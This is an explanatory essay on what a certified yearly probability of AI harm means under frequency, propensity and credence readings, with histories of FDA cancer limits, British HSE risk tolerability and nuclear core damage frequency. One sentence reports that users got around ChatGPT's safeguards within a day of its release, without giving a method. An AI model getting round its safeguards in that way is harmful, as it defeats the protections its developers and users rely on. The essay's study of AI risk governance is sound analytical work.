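# What a certified yearly probability of AI harm asserts: frequency, propensity and degree of belief

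## What "harm below one in a million per year" could mean

Engineers and regulators in several industries set a limit on the probability of a serious accident, for example one in a million per year, and a manufacturer or operator has to show that the probability lies below it. Nuclear reactors and passenger aircraft both have such limits, and some AI researchers want them for powerful AI systems. What the limit means depends on what a probability is, and philosophers and statisticians have disagreed about that since the nineteenth century. Some take it to be a share of countable cases or a physical feature of a machine, while others take it to be a degree of belief. Although they agree on nearly all the calculations, they disagree about what would make the result true.

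Suppose an AI system is about to take over a national electricity grid, where it will decide minute by minute which power stations to start and which lines to switch. The operator gives the regulator a certificate stating that the probability of the system causing harm is below one in a million per year. Harm here means a blackout that leaves a city without power for more than a day. In the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed guarantees of this form for real systems.

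The certificate depends on three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, including how a switching command changes the load on each line, how often lightning strikes, and how demand moves with the weather. The *safety specification* describes mathematically which effects are acceptable, in this case that no city loses power for more than a day. Engineers need the world model to state this specification, because a blackout is neither an input nor an output of the system. Without the model, they could only check rules about inputs and outputs, such as "never send this command when that line is full". The *verifier* is the procedure that produces a proof or a bound showing that the system meets the specification. The strongest result is a proof that the specification holds for every input. The grid certificate gives a weaker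 result, a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation. Weaker still is an estimate of such a limit that approaches the right value as computing time grows.

All of this holds relative to the world model. The verifier proves a theorem that violations have a probability below one in a million per year in that model. The theorem would remain true even if every city lost power tomorrow. To apply it to the real grid, someone has to add the claim that the model is good enough, and the possibility that it is not is called model error. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can and should include uncertainty about itself. In their simple example, the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, over n steps. They write that a system proved safe in the model should then be believed safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If a step on the grid is an hour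 and ε is one in a million, then over the 8,760 hours in a year the formula allows a failure probability of almost 0.9 per cent, some 8,700 times the certified limit. To stay within the limit, ε would have to be about one in ten billion per hour, and the verifier cannot establish that figure by checking the system against the model.

### Five readings of the number

On the simplest reading, *actual frequency*, the certificate is true if fewer than one in a million of the years in some real series are harmful. This reading works well for bridges. According to figures cited by Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. These rates don't depend on anyone's opinion, and anyone with the records can check them.

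The grid controller has no such record. If the operator runs it for five years and then replaces it, the share of harmful years can only be zero, one fifth, two fifths and so on. If no year is harmful, the certificate is true, however reckless the design was. A single harmful year makes it false, because the frequency is then 200,000 times the certified limit.

A longer series helps, but someone has to choose which similar cases to count. This set of cases is called the *reference class*. It might contain every grid that runs the same software, every AI system in charge of infrastructure, or every machine that has ever held a one-in-a-million certificate. The controller belongs to all of these classes, and each has its own frequency of harm, so on this reading a certificate is incomplete unless it names its reference class.

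Richard von Mises and Hans Reichenbach, who developed the frequency view in the early twentieth century, looked beyond the finite record to a *hypothetical frequency*, the share of harmful cases there would be if the situation were repeated without end. On this reading, the certificate is true if that share would settle below one in a million. One unlucky year no longer makes it false, but no finite record could strictly prove it true or false, because any finite run is compatible with any long-run share. The certificate also needs a list of what varies between repetitions, and how. If every storm and every kettle repeated exactly, and the controller always responded alike to the same input, each year might come out the same, and the share would then be zero or one. The world model contains such a list, so engineers can use it to simulate a billion years and count the blackouts. That these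 simulated years match the real grid is a further claim.

Karl Popper proposed in the 1950s that a probability can belong to a single set-up. A *propensity* is a physical tendency of that set-up to produce an outcome, as a radium atom has a tendency to decay within a given time even if no one ever observes another atom. On this reading, the certificate is true if the controller, grid, operators and weather together have a sufficiently weak tendency to black out a city. This can be true even of a unique system that runs for only a day. The tendency changes when technicians replace a sensor, but not when they learn more about the system. No instrument measures a propensity directly, so engineers estimate it from frequencies, physical theory or the tendencies of the parts. The set-up also needs as careful a description as the reference class did.

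Hypothetical frequencies and propensities both hold whatever anyone believes. The word *chance* covers any probability of which that is true, however one explains it.

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti treated probability as a degree of belief between 0 and 1, called a *credence*. Betting gives a rough way to measure it. Someone whose credence in a blackout this year is one in a million would pay up to one dollar for a ticket worth a million dollars if it happens. The measure is rough because people care about other things than expected dollars. On the *personal credence* reading, the certificate reports how confident the engineer who signed it is. It is false if the engineer privately has doubts, but a blackout does not make it false. Another engineer with the same data may hold a credence of one in a thousand, and provided each set of beliefs is consistent, neither has made a mistake. A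 regulator might still want the report if the signer has a good track record, but testing someone's one-in-a-million credences directly takes millions of forecasts.

Harold Jeffreys and E. T. Jaynes thought this left too much to personal judgment. According to *objective Bayesianism*, the evidence and the rules of reason determine, or nearly determine, the right credence. The certificate is then true if the available evidence supports a blackout to a degree below one in a million, even if nobody holds that credence. It is false if the calculation left out evidence or started from a *prior*, a probability given to a theory before the data, that the rules do not allow. Critics most strongly dispute whether any rules single out a prior.

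The discovery of an old fault would affect the certificate differently under each reading. Suppose that in the third year, with no harm so far, engineers find a software error that was there from the start and makes a blackout quite likely in any hot summer. The actual frequency of harm is still zero. On the propensity and hypothetical frequency readings, the certificate was false when it was signed. As a report of the signer's credence, it was true then but is now out of date. An objective Bayesian would ask what evidence the engineers had at the time. If they had looked properly and found nothing, the number was right then but is wrong now. A regulator deciding whether to punish the operator would care a good deal about which reading applied.

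Suppose instead that the blackout happens. On either chance reading the certificate may still be true, and the operator may blame bad luck, but that is a weak defence. Say the regulator had started with only a one-in-a-thousand suspicion that the certificate was badly wrong and the real figure was one in a hundred per year. The probability of a blackout within five years is about 5 per cent if the suspicion is right and five in a million if the certificate is right. After weighting these figures by the starting credences, the regulator should now consider the suspicion nearly ten times as probable as the certificate. With limits this small, even slight doubts about the calculation make an error in it a more likely explanation of an accident than bad luck.

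### Why the mathematics cannot choose

A reader cannot tell from the verifier's calculations which reading its designers used. The standard axioms, which Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1933, require that probabilities are never negative, that the probability of something certain is 1, and that the probabilities of events that exclude each other add up. Frequencies satisfy these axioms simply because of how counting works. For example, if 2 years in a hundred have a blackout from storms, 3 have one from software and none has both, then 5 have one or the other.

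Credences must obey the same rule if the believer wants to avoid certain loss. For example, someone might value a one-dollar ticket on a storm blackout at 2 cents, a ticket on a software blackout at 3 cents, and a ticket on either at 7 cents, while agreeing that the two cannot both happen. A trader can buy the two separate tickets from this person for 5 cents and sell back the combined one for 7. Whatever happens to the grid, the payouts cancel and the trader keeps 2 cents. Given the first two prices, only a price of 5 cents for the combined ticket prevents a sure loss. Objective Bayesians accept the same constraint and add others. Defenders of propensities usually treat additivity as part of what a propensity is.

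The readings do not all fit the probability axioms perfectly. Long-run frequencies can violate additivity when infinitely many events are involved. Paul Humphreys pointed out in 1985 that propensities are hard to reconcile with probabilities that run backwards in time. One can calculate the probability that a sensor had failed, given that the city went dark, but the blackout had no tendency to make the sensor fail an hour earlier. These are real difficulties for the theories concerned, but they do not change the calculations in the grid certificate, which give the same figure whichever reading its owner prefers. David Lewis's Principal Principle links two of the readings by requiring credence to equal known chance unless one has better evidence about the outcome, but it has to be added to the axioms.

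### Rates and probabilities

"One in a million per year" is, taken literally, a rate. A rate is an expected number of events per unit of time, and it can exceed 1. A machine that trips three times a year on average has a rate of 3 per year, while the probability of at least one trip in a year is about 95 per cent. The link between them is

P = 1 − exp(−rate × time),

where P is the probability of at least one event in the period. To see where it comes from, cut the period into n short slices. Each slice carries a probability of rate × time / n, so if the slices are independent the probability of getting through all of them is (1 − rate × time / n)ⁿ. As the slices shrink this approaches exp(−rate × time), and P is what remains.

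For very small rates, P is almost exactly rate × time, so a controller exactly at the limit has a probability of about 5 in 100,000 of causing harm over fifty years. If 10,000 such systems run for a century, they accumulate a million system-years, and the expected number of harms is one. That expectation is the same whether or not the systems are independent, but the chance of seeing any blackout is very different. Independent systems have a 63 per cent chance of at least one blackout between them over the century. If all 10,000 run the same software and fail together, there will most likely be no blackout, but there is roughly a one-in-10,000 chance of 10,000 blackouts at once.

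The formula also assumes that the rate stays constant, which may not hold for AI. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that powerful systems are likely to create unprecedented situations, so one should assume that conditions will change. A figure certified for next year therefore can't be extended to fifty years by multiplication alone.

If the yearly figure is a credence, it may not accumulate over time. Suppose an engineer is sure that the software is either permanently sound or so flawed that it will black out a city in its first year, and gives the flaw a credence of one in a million. The probability of a blackout in the first year then matches the certificate. Over fifty years it is still one in a million, because a first year without a blackout would show that the software is sound. For 10,000 copies over a century, the engineer expects 0.01 blackouts if each faulty copy fails once, while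 a constant yearly rate would give one. The constant rate assumes an independent risk each year, but the engineer's doubt is about whether the flaw exists at all. A regulator who sees only the yearly figure cannot tell which case applies.

Ordinary testing also involves both rates and credences. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, Dalrymple and colleagues write, one can conclude that its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles under the same conditions. The failure rate is a frequency or a propensity, and "probably" expresses a credence about it. Even at a true rate of exactly one in a million, 37 per cent of such test runs would be clean, and someone who began with a flat prior over possible rates would end up only 63 per cent sure that the rate was below one in a million. Being 95 per cent sure would take about three million clean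 miles. For the grid certificate, the same standard means three million clean system-years, or 10,000 controllers running without harm for three centuries. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that if human drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars, the old miles become weak evidence.

### Who asks for such numbers

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that once developers must produce quantitative assessments, society can demand a definite level of safety, for example "the frequency per year of adverse events of certain magnitudes". A societal risk curve sets such limits by magnitude, so it could allow a one-city blackout more often than a national one. They add that collective deliberation would ideally set the curve. Their language shifts between readings of probability. The risk curve is about frequencies, the definition of a guarantee allows a bound on the probability of harm,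 and the model-error example is about what one should believe. This is probably harmless in a research agenda, but a statute would need more precise wording.

In an interview with Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the paper's co-authors, took one in ten million per year as the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown. He argued that extinction is worse, so its acceptable chance "has got to be one in 100 million [to] one in a billion", apparently also per year. He concluded that present AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous.

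The multipliers are hard to reconcile with the other numbers in the interview. Matching each limit with its multiplier in order gives a present risk of one in a thousand per year in both cases. Whitworth also lists company leaders' estimates for catastrophe from AI: 10 per cent from Google's Sundar Pichai, 20 from Elon Musk and 25 from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. These are credences with no period attached. At one in a thousand per year, the risk would take about a century to reach 10 per cent and nearly three centuries to reach 25 per cent. If the 10 per cent applies to the next ten years, the yearly risk is about 1 per cent, which is a million to ten million times Russell's limit. Russell may have had a different estimate in mind, but a yearly limit cannot be compared with a forecast until the forecast's period is specified.

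Reports of Russell's position vary. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, gives the accepted meltdown risk as one in a million a year, ten times higher, and the tolerable extinction risk as one in 100 million, "like an asteroid". Scientists can estimate asteroid risk from craters and from counts of large objects near the Earth, but there is no comparable record for AI. Anyone compiling the actual frequency of human extinction would always find it to be zero, so Russell's limit has to concern a chance or a credence.

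Russell told Handelsblatt (2026) that the acceptable level for extinction would presumably be zero. That differs in kind from a limit of one in a billion. No amount of operation without incident could establish it, and a proof could do so only relative to a world model. Nor should a careful person hold it as a credence, because under Bayes's rule a credence of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Russell advised more generally, in NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, that governments should set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence. This is close to the risk curve, but doesn't specify the numbers.

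The companies that build the most capable models mostly do not use such limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that aviation and the British nuclear industry state acceptable risk in numbers, while AI developers rely on *capability thresholds*, which are levels of ability that trigger particular safeguards once a model reaches them. OpenAI's framework, for instance, defines its "High" threshold by capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored that framework at 0 per cent on the criterion of a fully quantitative risk tolerance, because the framework gave no numerical probability for any of its specific risks.

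A threshold of this kind contains no probability to interpret. Testers can check whether a model can find and exploit a software flaw, though they may not be sure they tried hard enough. How often harm would follow is a separate question that depends on who has access, what they want and which defences are in place. Ziosi and colleagues object that safeguards become hard to justify or calibrate once they are no longer tied to concrete accidents. They also note that many developers assess *marginal risk*, the increase over some baseline, and choose different baselines: human performance, their own previous model, or a competitor's model. If each new model is allowed to add a tenth to the risk of the one before, the total can more than double after eight releases even though no single increase looks large.

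Present methods cannot produce such a number, which gives developers a reason to avoid it. Testers who search for dangerous behaviour can show that it exists but not that they have found all of it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Capability tests do not provide the number either, since they measure what a model can do, and Ziosi and colleagues find little guidance on how to use the results in modelling actual harm. Some of the researchers they review propose combining the two approaches by deriving capability thresholds from numerical risk tiers and worked-out accident scenarios.

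## The one-in-a-million limit in food, cancer and public safety rules

The one-in-a-million limit entered safety regulation in two forms. In the 1970s the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted it as a limit on a person's lifetime risk of cancer from traces of animal drugs in food. In the 1980s the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates industrial safety in Britain, adopted it as a yearly risk of death so low that nobody needs to spend money reducing it. The grid certificate uses the British form, but most of the debate over whether the number has any basis is about the American form.

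### A number for "no residue"

In 1958 the US Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which barred from food any additive that caused cancer in people or animals. Congress later made an exception that let farmers give livestock a carcinogenic drug if tests found "no residue" of it in the meat, milk or eggs. The drug at issue was diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that makes cattle grow faster. Every test has a detection limit, so "no residue" could only mean less than the test could find. In *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington*, Rodricks (2019) recalls objecting as a young FDA scientist that a potent carcinogen could be legal at a higher concentration than a weak one because it was harder to detect.

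Rodricks found an alternative in a paper from the National Cancer Institute, Mantel and Bryan's *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents* (1961). Kelly (1991), in *The Myth of 10⁻⁶ as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*, says the paper grew out of the cranberry scare of 1959, when traces of a carcinogenic weedkiller turned up in the fruit shortly before Thanksgiving. The government wanted to know which doses of such substances were safe.

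Mantel and Bryan answered that no experiment can demonstrate absolute safety. If 100 mice receive a chemical and none develops a tumour, one can conclude with 99 per cent assurance only that the risk is below 4.5 per cent. Showing directly that it is below one in 100 million would take about 460 million tumour-free mice. They warned that demanding absolute safety can let large risks through, because officials who cannot get proof settle for a clean result in 100 animals. They proposed that regulators pick a very small risk, treat it as "virtual safety", and work out the corresponding dose. Their example was one in 100 million, which they called arbitrary. According to Kelly, Mantel said "We just pulled it out of a hat" when asked how he had chosen it.

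The FDA proposed the same figure in 1973 and also called it arbitrary. Its final rule of February 1977 raised the limit a hundredfold, to a lifetime risk of one in a million. The FDA explained its reasons most fully in 1979, in a text excerpted in *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979*. It said the stricter figure had been "unduly limiting without substantial compensation in terms of public health". It wanted the acceptable level to be as high as possible without significantly increasing the human cancer risk, so that people could use the drugs and additives Congress had meant to allow. Outside suggestions had ranged from 1 in 20,000 to one in 100 million. The FDA said it had found it difficult to choose between one in a million and one in 10,000, and had taken the more cautious figure.

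In the 1977 rule, the FDA mentioned for scale that the average American's risk of dying in a motor accident was about 1 in 4,000 per year. This compared a yearly risk with a lifetime one. Over 70 years, 1 in 4,000 per year comes to about 1 in 58, so the comparison understated the FDA's case by a factor of almost 70.

The limit determined how sensitive a manufacturer's residue test had to be, but did not directly set how much of a drug people could safely eat. *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* (1985) explains that the test had to detect any residue whose calculated lifetime risk reached one in a million. If the test missed a smaller amount, the FDA would still count the meat as free of the drug.

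### From mice to one in a million

The calculation starts with high doses, because a study of feasible size can only reveal risks of about one per cent or more. Suppose 10 out of 100 mice develop tumours. The observed rate is 10 per cent, but the true risk at that dose could be higher and the experimenters merely lucky. Mantel and Bryan therefore looked for the risk at which a result this good, 10 tumours or fewer, would occur only 1 per cent of the time. That risk is about 19.2 per cent, and it becomes the upper confidence limit. If no mouse develops a tumour, the same reasoning gives the equation

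(1 − P)¹⁰⁰ = 0.01,

and P is then 4.5 per cent.

The next step is to estimate the risk at doses too low for any experiment to detect an effect. The simplest way is to draw a straight line from the upper limit at the tested dose to zero risk at zero dose, which makes risk proportional to dose. Getting from 19.2 per cent to one in a million then means dividing the tested dose by 192,000. After a clean test, the divisor is 45,000. Rulis (1987) compared carcinogens using a similar line, drawn from the dose that gives half the animals tumours down to zero. On that line, a risk of one in a million corresponds to one 500,000th of the starting dose. Someone must still convert the mouse dose into a human one, and Mantel and Bryan left that to judgment and experience.

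They expressed each risk as a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, rather than using a straight line. They assumed that every tenfold cut in dose moves the risk one standard deviation further into the tail. A risk of 4.5 per cent lies at −1.695 and a risk of one in 100 million at −5.612. The gap is 3.917, so the dose has to fall by a factor of 10 to the power 3.917, or about 8,300. They thought one standard deviation per tenfold cut was cautious, since the figure is 10 to 50 for most poisons and about 3 for antibiotics.

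But those slopes come from doses high enough to produce observable effects, and the tail of a bell curve eventually falls much faster than a straight line. If risk is proportional to dose, the "virtually safe" dose after a clean test in 100 mice could carry a risk of about five in a million, or about 540 times the target. According to Rodricks, several publications had shown that the Mantel-Bryan method did not reliably give an upper bound on risk at low doses, while a straight line did. Rodricks remembers the straight line and the one-in-a-million limit being introduced together, although the text of the 1977 rule still specified the Mantel-Bryan calculation.

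The change of method affected the permitted dose more than the change in the risk limit did. After a clean test in 100 mice, Mantel and Bryan's method allows 1/8,300 of the tested dose when the limit is one in 100 million, and about 1/1,100 when it is one in a million. The straight-line method allows only 1/45,000 with a limit of one in a million. The limit therefore became a hundred times looser while the permitted dose became about five times smaller, which shows that a limit on calculated risk means very little unless the method of calculation is known.

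### What the cancer figure measures

Nobody could observe an added lifetime cancer risk of one in a million as a frequency. By Kelly's figures, about one American in three develops cancer, so a million people would have some 333,000 cases without the chemical. Chance alone would shift that total by several hundred, so one extra case would be undetectable.

The figure is also not a best estimate. After a clean test, the mouse data point to a risk of zero, but the calculation still starts from 4.5 per cent. The straight line is another cautious assumption, since the body may repair the damage from very small doses. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which adopted similar methods, warned in its 1986 guidelines on cancer risk that the true risk is unknown and may be as low as zero.

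The calculated limit also depends on the amount of testing. Under Mantel and Bryan's method, a clean result in 10 mice allows 1/190,000 of the tested dose, and a clean result in 1,000 mice allows 1/1,000. A manufacturer who pays for the larger study gets a limit 190 times higher for the same chemical. Mantel and Bryan regarded this as an advantage because it rewards companies for producing evidence. But because the calculated risk changes with the number of mice tested, it cannot be a propensity of the chemical, which stays the same.

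The 99 per cent describes the test and is not a credence. If the risk at the tested dose were above 4.5 per cent, fewer than one experiment in a hundred would produce no tumours. How sure anyone should then be that the risk is below 4.5 per cent depends on what they thought beforehand. The 99 per cent also leaves out the two largest doubts, which are whether the line has the right shape and whether people respond like mice. Rodricks recalls that the statistical models of the 1970s fitted the observed tumours equally well but gave widely different estimates at low doses. Mantel and Bryan pointed out that inbred laboratory mice tend to respond more uniformly than a mixed human population would.

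The most defensible reading is that the figure is an upper limit on a chance, given a model. Someone can accept that limit and have a much lower credence that the drug will give a particular person cancer. The limit could also be too low if people are more sensitive than mice.

### How a screening level became a target

The EPA had to deal with hundreds of carcinogens in air, water and soil, and by the late 1970s it was moving faster than the FDA. In its 1986 manual for Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites, the EPA asked for lifetime cancer risks between one in 10,000 and one in 10 million. The revised rules of 1990 narrowed the range to between one in 10,000 and one in a million, made one in a million the "point of departure" for discussing each site, and allowed risks above one in 10,000 in some circumstances.

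Many officials treated one in a million as the goal. Kelly, of the consultancy Delta Toxicology, telephoned the White House, the EPA, the FDA, Greenpeace and many others in 1991 to ask where the number came from, and none of them could produce a document. One official had assumed it was chosen because "one-in-a-million sounded like such a nice phrase". Another said that someone had chosen it because it was "doable". Kelly concluded that the number was completely arbitrary and that the FDA had never intended it as a definition of acceptable risk. The FDA had meant a level that was "essentially zero", below which it would not look further. Kelly compares turning that level into a goal with deciding that a car moving at under one mile per hour counts as standing still, and then making one mile per hour the motorway speed limit.

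"Completely arbitrary" fits Mantel and Bryan's one in 100 million, but it is too strong for the FDA's figure. The FDA's stated aims, to add no significant cancer risk and to keep useful drugs available, rule out very lax and very strict limits. But one in 300,000 would have met those aims about as well as one in a million, so convenience had some part in the choice. The FDA picked among powers of ten, and it openly wanted a limit that manufacturers could accept. Rodricks also calls the number a policy choice, not a scientific one. Kelly's complaint that there was almost no public debate is harder to assess, because Kelly counted two comments on the proposed rules, while the FDA referred in 1979 to "many comments" that the 1973 figure was too strict.

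Kelly's account of how the limit was later used is more persuasive. Agencies took a number that had been used to set how sensitive a meat test should be and used it to help decide how many millions to spend on a contaminated site, where the costs and the people exposed were quite different. They also applied it inconsistently. Kelly found that the EPA's target risks for arsenic differed by a factor of a million between regulations, and cites a review of 132 federal decisions in which the level agencies tolerated was closer to one in 10,000.

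### The British yearly figure

Regulators of industrial accidents usually work with yearly risks because they can compare them with yearly counts of deaths. The American engineer Chauncey Starr turned this comparison into a method in 1969. According to Quest Consultants' *Risk Acceptance Criteria or "How Safe is Safe Enough?"*, Starr proposed judging an industrial risk against the risks people already run, and separated voluntary risks, such as rock climbing, from involuntary ones.

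In 1986, a public inquiry into Sizewell B, a planned nuclear power station, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) distinguishes a tolerable risk from an acceptable one. People live with a tolerable risk for the sake of some benefit and expect someone to keep reducing it. They take an acceptable risk more or less as it is. HSE set the highest tolerable risk from any large industrial plant at one in 10,000 per year for a member of the public and one in 1,000 for a worker. It called one in a million per year "broadly acceptable". Between those upper limits and one in a million, an operator has to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, which means spending money on safety until the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly out of proportion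 to the gain.

HSE supported the figure of one in a million by comparing it with everyday risks. It is about the same as the risk of being electrocuted at home and about a hundredth of the risk of dying in traffic. HSE wrote that, given some benefit and proper precautions, a risk of this size "does not worry us or cause us to alter our ordinary behaviour". Unlike the cancer figures, these comparisons use actual frequencies. HSE reported 40 deaths a year from electricity in the home, or 0.7 per million in a population of about 57 million.

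This is a better argument than the FDA had for its number, but people accept the risk from their own wiring because they chose it and use it every day. They might not accept an equal risk from a nearby chemical works. HSE acknowledged that people want involuntary risks "reduced to very low levels indeed" compared to the ones they accept for themselves. Its list of familiar risks includes one that is plainly involuntary, death by lightning, at one in 10 million per year. Using lightning as the benchmark would have given a limit ten times stricter.

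The comparison also puts electrocutions, which can be counted, beside a risk that has to be calculated. For a plant that has never had a serious accident, engineers combine failure rates, weather and the likely dose to a hypothetical person living at a particular spot. HSE cautioned that some such estimates are "no more than a complex set of expert judgements". Its explanation of risk also shifts between interpretations of probability. HSE describes estimating a risk as calculating "how often it is likely to happen", which suggests a frequency, but its example of a chance is that of a favourite horse winning a race, which is run only once. HSE was more careful about reference classes. It pointed out that a national average risk of dying while hang-gliding would be meaningless, because what matters is the risk to people who go hang-gliding.

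In 2001 HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the scheme beyond nuclear power. For sites with major chemical hazards, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* sets out what each level requires. An operator whose risk is broadly acceptable can mostly rely on following up-to-date codes and good practice. In the middle region, the operator must make a specific case, which needs more detail as the risk increases. An intolerable risk must be reduced almost whatever the cost. In June 2025 HSE announced that it was reviewing its guidelines for inspectors on reasonable practicability and moving the framework to new web pages. It said it did not intend to change its principles.

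### Lifetime and yearly risks

HSE had to convert between the two kinds of risk when it compared radiation with accidents. A nuclear worker's added risk of fatal cancer is close to zero for the first 10 to 20 years and peaks 10 to 20 years after the exposure stops. To compare this with the risk of a fall or an explosion, HSE divided the total risk evenly over the years of exposure. The resulting yearly figure is an average, not the risk a worker faces in any particular year. It also treats all deaths alike, although a radiation cancer shortens life by about 15 years on average and a fatal accident by about 35. HSE suggested that one could correct for this by multiplying the cancer risk by 15/35, or 0.43.

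The FDA's limit is a lifetime risk of one in a million, or about 1.4 in 100 million per year when divided by 70 years. HSE's limit of one in a million per year is 70 times as high, so HSE did not get it by converting the FDA's. The table gives the main figures per lifetime and per year, assuming a 70-year life and an even spread of risk.

| Limit | Outcome | Per year | Over 70 years |
|---|---|---|---|
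| Mantel and Bryan, "virtual safety" | cancer | 1.4 in 10 billion | **1 in 100 million** |
| FDA, 1977 | cancer | 1.4 in 100 million | **1 in a million** |
| EPA, lenient end of the 1990 range | cancer | 1.4 in a million | **1 in 10,000** |
| HSE, broadly acceptable | death | **1 in a million** | 1 in 14,000 |
| HSE, most the public should tolerate | death | **1 in 10,000** | 1 in 143 |

*Bold marks the figure as each source stated it.*

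HSE's broadly acceptable level is thus close to the lenient end of the EPA's range. If all 220 million Americans of 1977 had been exposed at exactly the FDA's limit, and the calculated risk had been accurate, about three a year would have developed cancer as a result, whereas at HSE's level about 220 a year would have died.

HSE's figure also applies to a person, not to an accident. Suppose 100,000 people live around a plant, and an accident would kill 1,000 of them at random. If the accident had a probability of one in 10,000 per year, each neighbour's risk of being killed by it would be one in a million per year. HSE dealt with large accidents separately, as "societal risk". It compared them with a flood over the Thames Barrier and an explosion at the Canvey Island chemical works, and suggested that society should tolerate a probability of at most one in 1,000 per year for a major accident,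 and a lower figure where it can choose whether to take the risk, as with nuclear power.

HSE's broadly acceptable level applies to one person's risk of death, so it is no precedent for the grid certificate, which limits the probability of the blackout itself. In human extinction the two risks are equal, because everyone dies. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction would therefore put each person exactly at HSE's broadly acceptable level. Anyone who wants a stricter limit, as Russell does, has to argue from what is lost when everyone dies at once.

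## Nuclear reactors: core damage per reactor-year

Nuclear regulators limit the probability of an accident as well as each neighbour's risk of dying in one, so their rules are a closer precedent for the grid certificate. The accident they most often limit is *core damage*, in which a reactor's fuel overheats badly enough to break up or melt. They express its frequency per reactor-year, meaning one year of operation by one reactor. Engineers do not get this figure by counting accidents. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026), an international survey of regulators, defines *core damage frequency* as "the probability per reactor-year of an accident that results in core damage".

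### How engineers compute it

Most plants have never had core damage, so engineers calculate the figure from smaller failures that do happen. They start with the rate of an *initiating event*, such as a burst pipe or a power cut, and multiply it by the probabilities that the safety systems then fail. An *event tree* sets out the possible combinations of working and failed safety systems.

Suppose a plant loses its connection to the grid once in 20 years, a rate of 0.05 per year. The reactor shuts down, but its fuel still gives off heat, and pumps must keep cooling it. Two diesel generators should start and power the pumps. If both fail, a pump driven by the reactor's steam can cool the core until the pump's control batteries run out, which gives the operators a few hours to restore grid power. Assume each diesel fails 3 times in 100, the steam-driven pump fails once in 10, and grid power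 comes back too late once in 5.

| Diesels | Steam-driven pump | Grid power | Core | Frequency per million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least one starts | not needed | not needed | safe | 49,955 |
| both fail | works | back in time | safe | 32.4 |
| both fail | works | back too late | **damaged** | 8.1 |
| both fail | fails | too late to help | **damaged** | 4.5 |

For example, the third row is 0.05 × 0.0009 × 0.9 × 0.2. Adding the two damaged rows gives a core damage frequency of 12.6 in a million per year, or one in 79,000. A full assessment repeats this calculation for every other initiating event, including fires and earthquakes, and adds up the results.

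The 0.0009 probability that both diesels fail is 0.03 × 0.03, which assumes that they fail independently. But they may share a fuel supplier, a maintenance crew and a basement. If a tenth of each diesel's failures come from a cause that disables both, the probability of losing both rises to 0.003 + 0.027², or 0.0037, and the core damage frequency quadruples to 52 in a million. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, a single tsunami knocked out nearly all the site's diesel generators.

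Some inputs are ordinary frequencies, because utilities record power cuts and test their diesel generators. The result is more like a propensity, because it combines the tendencies of the parts into one for the whole plant. The result is correct only if the tree includes every important route to core damage. In 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) agreed with a commenter who quoted an engineering academy's warning that advanced reactors will always produce accident scenarios their designers did not expect.

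Different analysts can also get very different results for similar plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a longtime critic of the industry's risk studies, cites Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. Analysts first calculated that Watts Bar was about 13 times more likely to have an accident. After redoing some of the work, they calculated that it was only twice as likely, so at least one of those ratios was badly wrong.

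Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, want AI developers to adapt event trees to their systems. They acknowledge that this is harder than for reactors, because a model's internal workings come from training and its developers have no full blueprint of them. Engineers can estimate how often a diesel generator fails by testing similar generators, but nobody has comparable failure records for the parts of a neural network.

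### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, led the first full calculation of this kind for the US government. The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, also known as WASH-1400, analysed one plant in Virginia and one in Pennsylvania and put the likelihood of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. Rasmussen's team expected most melts to kill few people or none. They estimated that 100 reactors would cause an accident with 1,000 or more deaths about once in a million years, the same rate they gave for meteorites. They thought their accident probabilities might be off by a factor of five in either direction.

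The NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the group praised the study's event trees and recommended wider use of the method. It could not tell whether the core melt figure was too high or too low, but it concluded that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty. The data were thin, operators' behaviour in an accident was hard to predict, and the treatment of shared failures was weak. When Rasmussen's team did not know how closely two failures were linked, it often took the geometric mean of the probabilities under full independence and full dependence. For the diesels above, that is the square root of 0.0009 × 0.03, or 0.0052, a figure that no diesel test supports.

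In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it did not regard the overall risk estimate as reliable. Two months later, about half the core melted in Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American commercial reactors had by then run for roughly 400 to 500 reactor-years. At Rasmussen's figure of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a melt in that time was little more than 2 per cent. The accident is therefore evidence against his figure, though a single event cannot refute it.

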